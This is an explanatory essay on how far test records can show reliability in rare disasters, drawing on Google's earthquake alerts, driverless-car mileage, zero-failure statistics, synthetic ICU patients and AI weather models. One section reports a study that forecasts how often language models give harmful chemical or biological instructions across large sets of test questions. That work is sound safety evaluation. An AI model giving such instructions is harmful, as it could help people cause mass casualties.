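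The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system sent only 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake, while half a million people received the lower-level alert. Ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. The system also underestimated the magnitude-7.5 earthquake later that day, putting it at 6.3 at most, and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. It is not known how many of them the louder Take Action alert would have saved, because half a minute is not long to wake up and get out of a block of flats.

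Several problems combined. As Finazzi and colleagues describe, the rupture spread along 350 km of faults and took almost 80 seconds, but Google's algorithm stopped revising its estimate ten seconds after detecting the earthquake. Google had set this limit partly to stop stray readings from causing alerts over much too large an area. The earthquake also started slowly, and many of the phones used as sensors were noisy and reacted late. Finally, the system sent Be Aware alerts based on its first estimate, which was wrong. These alerts made phones vibrate, which prevented them from measuring the ground and made the error harder to correct.

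Google's researchers extended the ten seconds to 30, became more selective about which phones to use, and kept alerts from vibrating the phones that were acting as sensors. Then they ran the 2023 earthquake through the revised algorithm. The magnitude estimate started at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. The system would have sent 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

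This result is encouraging but does not come from an independent test. UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas* shows that the researchers used data from the same earthquake that had shown them what to fix. The first estimate would also have been nearly as wrong as before, so people close to the epicentre would have gained little.

EQN did better with far fewer phones. Finazzi and colleagues report that it sent strong-shaking warnings to 382 users about 13 seconds after the earthquake began, and that some of them had up to 58 seconds before dangerous shaking arrived. EQN sets its warning areas from the first few seconds of shaking, before the earthquake reaches its full size, so the warning can be too weak for people far along the fault. Users in Antakya, which suffered some of the worst shaking, were warned about a minute ahead, but only of moderate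 shaking.

The earthquake was rare and extreme, and it was correlated, since it shook millions of phones at once and the system's own alerts then disturbed them. But it was not unexpected, because it broke faults that seismologists had already mapped as active, and warning algorithms were known to underestimate very large earthquakes. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) fed the recorded shaking to EPIC, an algorithm used in the official US warning system, and its magnitude estimate peaked at 6.7. They had expected EPIC to underestimate the magnitude, but Google's system underestimated it by much more.

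In ISO 21448 terms, a very large earthquake was a known hazardous scenario for any system of this kind. The vibrating phones look more like an unknown one. Replaying old recordings would probably not have exposed that fault, because phones in a recording don't react to a new algorithm's alerts.

An earthquake is also easier to foresee than to test for. Marcou and colleagues note that no earthquake above magnitude 7.5 had struck directly beneath a large population covered by a conventional warning network, so even official systems had not been tested by one. Google could have had only a few phone recordings of similar earthquakes. Google's disclosure afterwards is harder to defend, because it told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well" but published the details only in 2025. In the meantime, other countries could have been relying on the system instead of building their own.

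(The system ran on conventional signal-processing rules, to which Google is now adding AI models, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. A trained model would have faced much the same problem, because nearly all of its examples would have been smaller earthquakes.)

### How the system has done since

*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. This is an improvement for typical earthquakes. But the system sends alerts for about 60 earthquakes a month, few of which are very large, and it could misjudge the magnitude of every very large one without much effect on the median.

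When a magnitude-6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara in April 2025, alerts reached more than 16 million users, according to Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google. They found that 90% of the people in the shaken region lived where a Be Aware alert came in time. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but only about 1% of them were in areas that got the top-level Take Action alert, which arrived after the shaking did.

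The system's final estimate was 6.04, only slightly too low, but it made the Take Action area so small that much of it was sea. Most of the 8 million still got a Be Aware alert. That was useful at 12:49 p.m., but the researchers acknowledge that it would not have woken most people at night. They also call magnitude 6.2 a "sweet spot", large enough to trigger widespread alerts but below the range where magnitude is hardest to estimate.

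Within minutes of the main earthquake, the system estimated an early aftershock at magnitude 4.1 and sent no alert, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. The researchers suspect the estimate was low partly because millions of people had just received an alert and were handling their phones, and partly because the ground was still shaking from the main earthquake. Both would again have caused correlated errors across many phones.

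Google's Android-based earthquake detector can also raise false alarms. In February 2025, it warned people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of an earthquake that did not happen, and Google switched it off in Brazil while investigating, according to The Verge's *Google's Android-based earthquake detector had a false alarm*. Adjusting an algorithm to detect large earthquakes more readily risks more false alarms.

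The June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela are the best test so far of the changes made after 2023, because Google could not have tuned the algorithm to them in advance. A magnitude-7.2 earthquake struck the north of the country on 24 June, and one of magnitude 7.5 followed about 39 seconds later. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that phones picked up the first waves within three seconds and that the first warnings went out six seconds later. Nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were Take Action alerts, compared with 469 in 2023. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, a developer of the system said that shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the alert in videos that people posted.

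That was far better than in Türkiye, although it is hard to say how good it was. The Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report No.1* (2026) estimated that about 3.9 million people were exposed to severe shaking, so the top-level alerts reached at most about 36% of them. Some of the others will have had no Android phone, or shared one. The videos are a skewed sample, because people who died or whose alert came late are less likely to have posted a video. At least 2,295 people had died by 3 July, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026).

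The system also treated the two Venezuelan earthquakes as one large event. This may have done little harm, since people needed to take cover in either case. In the Marmara sequence, however, the system merged a magnitude 5.0 aftershock with a smaller one that struck 22 seconds earlier, and sent no alert for either.

In October 2026 Google extended its Android earthquake alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, including Guatemala and Panama, according to *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026). The system will probably record many small earthquakes in the new areas within months, but decades may pass before a large one occurs in any of them.

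## What a clean test record can prove

The developers of the invented dispatch centre's model could use statistics to calculate exactly how much testing without a failure would be enough, provided the tests were independent and resembled real use. However, emergencies tend to violate both conditions.

Suppose a system fails each test with some unknown probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

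For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred tests without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%.

The "95% confidence" attached to this bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calls these two meanings of confidence radically different.

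### 275 million miles

The best-known use of the bound is in a RAND Corporation study, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). *Driving to Safety* calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

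That is the best case, and one death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit.

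Waymo has almost reached the RAND figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its record isn't spotless, but it reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about everyday city driving. However, Waymo had to carry passengers for years to collect that evidence, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before its cars went on sale.

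The miles also come from many different versions of the car's software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, points out that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Few of the miles can have been driven during a disaster, so the total is very weak evidence of how the cars would behave in one.

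### One earthquake is one trial

A dispatch model can't have a clean record in this sense because it misses some emergencies every day. Its testers look instead at its average performance, which can almost completely hide a disaster.

Suppose the invented centre's developers raise the model's sensitivity to 95% on ordinary calls, but it catches only 50% of life-threatening calls during a disaster. If 0.1% of the year's life-threatening calls come from a disaster, the overall sensitivity is 0.999 × 95% + 0.001 × 50% = 94.955%. About 18 of the centre's 18,250 life-threatening calls that year come from the disaster, and the model misses about eight more of them than it would at 95% sensitivity. Chance can easily move the yearly figure by 0.3 percentage points, roughly seven times the disaster's effect. Even if the model missed every life-threatening call during the disaster, its overall sensitivity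 would be 94.905%.

Testers can avoid this by reporting the disaster calls separately, but calls from a single disaster aren't independent tests, however many there are. Suppose an earthquake produces 500 life-threatening calls and the model catches them all. Applying the 3/n rule to the calls would suggest that it misses fewer than 0.6% of emergencies in earthquakes. But the rule assumes independent calls, and these all came from the same city at the same hour, over the same telephone network. If the earthquake happened to strike on a quiet afternoon and leave the lines working, that one piece of luck helped the model with all 500 calls.

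Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls in each disaster and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two calls from the same disaster. If the correlation is only 0.1, the 500 calls are worth about ten independent ones, and if it is 0.5, they are worth about two.

Software failures often cluster even without a disaster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons. One failure may corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next, or operating conditions may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. They also found that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a long clean run could also come from a system that fails rarely but then fails many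 times in succession. A few isolated failures are some evidence that the system's failures don't cluster in this way.

For questions about disasters, then, the sensible unit of evidence is the disaster. The centre would first have to define failure, perhaps as missing more than a fifth of life-threatening calls during the event. The formula then gives these limits:

| Disasters handled without a failure | Highest chance of failure per disaster that the record can't rule out |
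|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A city that has a disaster every ten years would need nearly six centuries to reach the 5% row. Cities could pool their records, but a flood in one and a blackout in another are hardly repetitions of the same test. (The 63% is not a prediction. A system that has come through three disasters may be excellent, but three disasters are too few to show it.)

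Engineers can learn far more from a single failure than from a single success. When Google's alerts badly underestimated a large earthquake in Türkiye one morning, its engineers learned that the system could fail this way and found several reasons why. Had the alerts worked, they would have known much less about what might go wrong next time.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

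Aircraft engineers can run as many tests as their budget allows, but they are permitted only a tiny failure rate. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

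Butler and Finelli examined whether fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement could avoid the wait. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

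Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. The paper cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

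They also calculated that, for an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so after a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should give the system only a 50% chance of running another thousand without one.

A dispatch tool doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and people already tolerate far higher rates from the scripts dispatchers use now. The aircraft argument still applies to disasters, because it depends on the permitted failure rate multiplied by the number of tests. Engineers can't use a million tests to show that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion, or three tests to show that it meets a limit of one in ten.

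Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that is rarely called on needs fewer tests to meet a given standard per hour. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aircraft standard in about 16 days. A disaster procedure is also rarely needed, so 299 simulated earthquakes without a failure might be enough, and a computer could perhaps run them overnight.

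Simulated testing is only useful if the simulated earthquakes are like real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up can be trusted, including the method for deciding whether an answer is correct. They also complain that people credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They proposed none, because the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

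### Adding what is known before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have built it from a few simple parts, or proved mathematically that its program matches its specification. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. It starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate seems before the tests, and updates it with the results.

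Few engineers could honestly specify a probability for every possible failure rate, and with only a handful of tests, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea behind a more cautious method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1%", and then uses whichever prior gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit this statement.

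For a clean record, the most pessimistic prior is simple. It puts all the favourable probability at the worst rate that the engineer's statement allows, and all the rest just above the rate that would be unacceptable. Suppose the dispatch centre wants to be 95% sure that its system fails in fewer than 10% of disasters, and its engineers begin 90% sure that the rate is below 1%. After n disasters without a failure, the confidence they can claim is

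0.9 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ).

The engineers' confidence is 92.3% after three disasters without a failure, and it passes 95% after eight. Reaching 95% confidence with the zero-failure bound would have taken 29. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but people use both to make decisions. If the engineers had started only 50% sure, they would have needed 31 disasters, so a weak prior would not have reduced the testing required.

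The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best grounds may come from a separate safety system that is much simpler than the AI, such as one that only brings a car to a safe stop. If it doesn't need machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods and look up how often similar systems that passed such checks later proved faulty. In the dispatch centre, the equivalent might be a few lines of code that switch the model off when calls exceed 100 an hour.

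Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about how much this could achieve. A proof can contain mistakes, and even a correct one applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Engineers could prove that the dispatch rule switches the model off at 101 calls an hour, but not that 100 is the right limit, or that the call counter will work when the telephone exchange is damaged. A development method's good track record also provides limited assurance. If all ten projects that used a method succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%.

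Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Salako and Zhao warn that if engineers start with too little confidence and allow for clustered failures, a growing clean record can eventually make them less sure that the system is reliable enough.

Prior evidence can reduce the number of disasters needed from 29 to eight. This matters if testers can simulate disasters convincingly or pool real ones from many cities, but a single centre waiting for its own earthquakes will not have even eight.

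### Koopman's heavy tail

These calculations, Bayesian or not, treat the failure rate as one number. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman considers the kinds of failure that make up that rate, and warns that developers may never make a driverless car acceptably safe just by driving it and fixing each failure as it appears.

Two imaginary cities show why. Each city's dispatch centre takes 365,000 calls a year, and one call in 1,000 is of an unusual kind that the model can't handle. The first city has ten such kinds, each making up one call in 10,000. The second has 100,000 such kinds, each making up one call in 100 million.

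| | Ten odd kinds | 100,000 odd kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Odd calls in the first year | 365 | 365 |
| Different kinds among them | 10 | About 364 |
| Odd calls in the second year, after fixing every kind seen | 0 | About 364 |

The developers in the second city have done 36 times as much repair work and achieved almost nothing. The risk there has a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of it comes from events that are each extremely rare.

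Developers can tell which city they are in by counting the kinds of call that have appeared exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of calls gives a good estimate of how often a new kind will appear. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The count will almost certainly be zero in the first city and is about 364 in the second, where roughly one call in 1,000 will still be of a new kind.

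*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) extends the argument to new combinations of familiar things. A driverless car's training data will contain plenty of stop signs, poles and pedestrians. But a person resting a hand on a signpost looks much like a construction worker holding up a stop sign, and in the second case the car should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of objects in them.

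The developers in the second city may do much better than the table suggests, because teaching a model about one flooded street could help it with a thousand others. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes also suggests that its cars get through most surprises without hurting anyone. Koopman says developers should generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situation. But retraining doesn't always fix even a known problem. He cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

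Nobody knows how heavy the tail is, and Koopman says only that it might be too heavy to deal with by training. He thinks robotaxi companies have in effect conceded this by employing remote assistants to help cars that are unsure what to do. Remote assistance is a reasonable answer to surprises that arrive one at a time, but he warns that companies also need enough assistants for a power cut, hurricane or earthquake, when many cars will need help at once. San Francisco's 2025 blackout had already caused such a backlog of requests.

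### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A company may likewise test a chatbot on a few thousand questions before people ask it billions. If one question in a million would lead it to give dangerous instructions, the test will very probably miss the problem.

A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability that each question would produce the harmful behaviour, rather than recording a pass or a failure. With this method, a test of 1,000 questions with no failures still gives 1,000 probabilities, and the highest of these show how close the model came to failing.

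To extrapolate from them, the researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. It works because the upper ends of many different distributions have one of only three shapes. The researchers assumed one of these, the Gumbel shape. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that scored higher. With a Gumbel tail, the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line, so they fitted a line through the top ten and extended it.

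Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then have a one-in-100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a one-in-ten chance. A developer could predict this rise in risk without having observed any harmful answers.

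The main experiment tested four of Anthropic's models from 2024 on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, though a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

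The method's forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

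The method did better at forecasting how often especially risky questions would turn up when the test had contained none. Its typical error on this task was a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of thousands. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. That chance can be high even when every question is fairly safe. Applying the 3/n rule in reverse, if 300,000 questions each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer.

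These forecasts are useful, given that the alternative is to assume that a clean test means no risk. But they depend on just ten data points, so a different sample of questions can change them considerably. The largest simulated deployments were also far smaller than real ones, because checking a forecast for a billion questions would require asking that many.

A dispatch centre could use the same idea. A year of calls contains many emergencies that the model only just recognised, and the ones it came closest to missing could help to forecast how many it will miss entirely over the next ten years of ordinary calls.

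The method assumes that the questions in the test and the questions in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. They note that attackers may change their questions in response to the model, and that people may start using it in new settings. An earthquake changes the calls to an emergency centre far more abruptly. The new calls come from a different source than those the centre has sampled all year, so even the extremes of that sample can't predict them, just as flood records can't predict the height of the water after a dam bursts.

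Extrapolation also assumes that a system's performance declines smoothly as conditions worsen, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that software often doesn't behave this way. The ten-second limit in Google's earthquake algorithm would have made almost no difference to its errors on thousands of smaller earthquakes, because most of those earthquakes stop growing within ten seconds. Even a line that fitted those errors perfectly would not have revealed what went wrong in Türkiye.

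## How extreme scenarios are chosen and built

Testing on ordinary records can't reveal failures that occur only in conditions more extreme than those recorded, so testers need harder cases from other sources. They can replay past disasters, work backwards from a harm they fear to what could cause it, or create new cases by altering patient records, training data, inputs or equipment.

### Replaying past disasters

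Testers can replay recordings of a past disaster through a system as if they were live data, then compare the output with what happened. The engineers behind ShakeAlert, the official earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, do this before they change its software. *Earthquake early warning ShakeAlert system testing and certification platform* describes a set of more than 120 events, including local and distant earthquakes. The new software also runs on live data alongside the current version for at least two weeks, according to *Developments in EEW testing*.

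In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) built a similar collection for weather forecasting. It covers heat waves, freezes, severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain) from 2020 to 2024. They also included near misses, because a model that predicts disaster too often would score well on a test made up only of disasters. They found no comprehensive free archive of such events outside the United States, so they filled the gap with news reports, research papers and colleagues' suggestions. Some newer AI models have trained on those same years, which makes the test too easy for them.

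A replay of a past disaster also depends on the instruments that recorded it. Lux, Henson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers in the Epic Earthquake Early Warning* that ShakeAlert's historical recordings come mainly from older or foreign earthquakes, many of them measured by a different network, so replaying them doesn't accurately show how the present network would perform. They instead ran five simulated magnitude-7 earthquakes on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco, through ShakeAlert's EPIC algorithm, using the current stations. This removes the mismatch, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated shaking is.

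The invented dispatch centre could replay calls from another city's earthquake. The accents, street names and telephone network would differ from its own. The conversations would also be fixed, so if the model's alert prompted a dispatcher to ask a new question, the recording would not contain the caller's answer.

### Working back from the harm

Hazard analysis doesn't need a past disaster. Analysts start with a harm they want to prevent and work back to the conditions that could cause it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which has four steps. For the dispatch centre, they might go like this:

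1. Define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss might be the death of someone trapped under a wall, and the hazard a life-threatening call that waits behind minor ones.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The model flags calls, the dispatcher sends ambulances and the crews report what they find.
3. Ask how each action could be unsafe. A correct flag is useless if it appears after the dispatcher has hung up.
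4. Ask what could cause that. A surge of calls might slow the servers, or staff might have covered the alert window with another one.

The method covers accidents in which no part fails. Suppose the model correctly flags 100 calls in ten minutes, the screen lists the newest first as designed, and the dispatchers work from the top as trained. The oldest call may never get an ambulance, even though testing each part separately would find nothing wrong.

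Analysts then have to decide how severe the conditions should be. Dam engineers use the maximum credible earthquake as a reference. *ECB 2015-5* (2015), guidance from the US Army Corps of Engineers, defines it as the largest earthquake that a particular source can reasonably be expected to produce, based on geological evidence. The guidance also notes that one site may need several such earthquakes, because nearby faults differ in distance and in how they shake the ground. According to dam-safety training material from the US emergency agency, FEMA (2023), a dam may suffer severe damage in the strongest earthquake it is designed for, but it must not release its reservoir or cause deaths.

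A dispatch centre could write a similar requirement. It might allow the AI model to fail during the centre's reference earthquake, as long as the centre keeps track of every life-threatening call.

The largest earthquake isn't necessarily the worst one for the software. A moderate earthquake that leaves the telephone network intact could produce more calls than a huge one that destroys it. Analysts can also misjudge which scenarios are reasonable to expect, and they are unlikely to include a hazard that none of them has thought of.

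### Synthetic patients

Testers can also alter ordinary records until they describe an emergency. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues did this to test models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. They trained the models on two public datasets, MIMIC-III (21,139 records) and eICU (30,681 records). Each record covers 48 hours of measurements such as blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. About one patient in eight died.

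The researchers started from real patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs. They moved one or more of those signs into a range considered critical in the medical literature, while staying between the lowest and highest values in the data. This produced nearly all of their 177,507 test cases.

The researchers made the other 12 cases by gradient ascent, which keeps the model fixed and repeatedly makes small changes to the patient's measurements, choosing those that increase the model's error fastest. This produced a healthy patient who steadily deteriorated over two days. Two doctors reviewed all 12 cases and agreed that each deserved a high risk score.

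Overall, the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries, but that average conceals large differences. For three of the models trained on MIMIC-III, the shares of critical cases recognised were:

| Model | One vital sign critical | Several critical |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM, a neural network that reads the hours in order | 37.8% | 45.7% |
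| Channel-wise LSTM, which first reads each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

The three models averaged 44% accuracy on the 12 deteriorating patients. The channel-wise model also gave 15 severe brain injuries a risk of almost zero. Transformers, a newer kind of neural network, responded better to several vital signs but still missed dangerously slow breathing and high fever. Giving the rare deaths more weight in training or adding artificial examples of them helped very little.

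Ordinary testing had not suggested results this poor. Pias and colleagues report that their tree-based models, another common type, performed well overall on the original test data but also responded poorly to many of the critical cases. The clearest comparison comes from a separate model that predicts five-year breast cancer survival. Its accuracy for patients who died was about 90% on ordinary test data, but its average accuracy on the synthetic cases was 48.9%.

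The 66% is not an estimate of the share of dying patients a hospital would miss. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the mortality cases, and the researchers inferred the other labels from textbook ranges. Some of those labels may be wrong, since a patient whose blood pressure stays dangerously high for two days may well survive. Changing one vital sign and leaving the rest healthy can also create a patient who could hardly exist, such as one who barely breathes for 48 hours but has normal oxygen levels. The 177,507 cases come from only eight real patients, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

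An extreme test case can reveal a fault in a model even when the correct output is unknown. For example, if the predicted probability of death hardly changes as a patient's breathing slows towards zero, the model has not learned that breathing matters. Testers could look for similar faults in a dispatch model by taking a transcript about a minor fall and adding signs of a crushed leg one sentence at a time.

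### Extremes withheld from training

Another way to find out how a model handles unfamiliar events is to remove the most extreme events from its training data and then test it on them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI weather model whose training data cover the world's weather from 1979 to 2015.

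Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower air pressure at the centre. The researchers removed from the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. Because a model might do worse simply from having less data, they also trained a version with a quarter of the data removed at random but every strong cyclone kept. They trained two more versions, each without the strong cyclones from a single ocean basin. They trained every version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

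| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | In between, for storms in that basin |

The researchers counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure fell below 970 hPa. The model trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When they started it from a storm that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken, as if returning it to the strengths in its training data. All its forecasts for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, had the storm weakening at first. UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* explains that underestimating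 a storm is worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate may cause a needless evacuation, but an underestimate leaves people in the path of a Category 5 storm.

This model did about as well as the others on everyday weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, so a developer who looked only at ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

The versions trained without strong cyclones from one basin did much better, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. They seem to have generalized from strong storms in one ocean to those in another. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way. The training data still contained plenty of them, with equally low pressures, but different physical processes drive them. The comparison between oceans isn't perfectly even, since the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the data removed in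 the global version.

Dubai's floods of April 2024 gave researchers a natural version of the one-basin test. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport had 144 mm of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth. Average rainfall over a square 100 km wide around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the most in that area in the training data was 33 mm, according to *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025). Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead. Another AI model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm the day before.

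The researchers distinguish between extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker rain in the same place, and translocation, in which it learns from equally heavy rain elsewhere. They favour translocation as the explanation because the training data contained many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and because GraphCast's forecast for Dubai drew on conditions across much of the globe. They did not test this directly by retraining GraphCast without those storms, which would have been very expensive.

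GraphCast also underestimated the heaviest rainfall worldwide. In five storms that each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. A model that puts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the rain fell and once where it didn't, so training encourages it to spread the rain out. GraphCast's success in Dubai is therefore weak evidence that it could forecast world-record rainfall.

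Other models may extrapolate better. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates realistic rainfall. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced many storms in the withheld range. They did give it each storm's initial rainfall and tell it to generate an extreme storm, which is easier than recognising unprompted that one is coming. (For record-breaking weather in general, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, found that physics-based models still have the advantage, though the evidence is narrower than for other extremes.)

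Withholding is the cleanest of these methods, because the test events are real and the model cannot have seen them. But it tests a way of training a model rather than the finished product, which has normally learned from every extreme available. It also takes a lot of computing. Training one full FourCastNet took about a week on four powerful chips, and Sun and colleagues needed 25 versions. A dispatch model is much smaller, so its developer could retrain it without any calls about a past flood and see how many flood calls the new version recognises, but a city that only buys the model usually can't.

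### Degraded inputs

In a disaster, a system may fail because the audio or images it receives are poor. Testers can check for this by degrading ordinary inputs in steps. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a speech-recognition benchmark, degrades Amharic recordings with background noise, distortion, electrical hum, narrower bandwidth and brief dropouts, each at several levels of severity.

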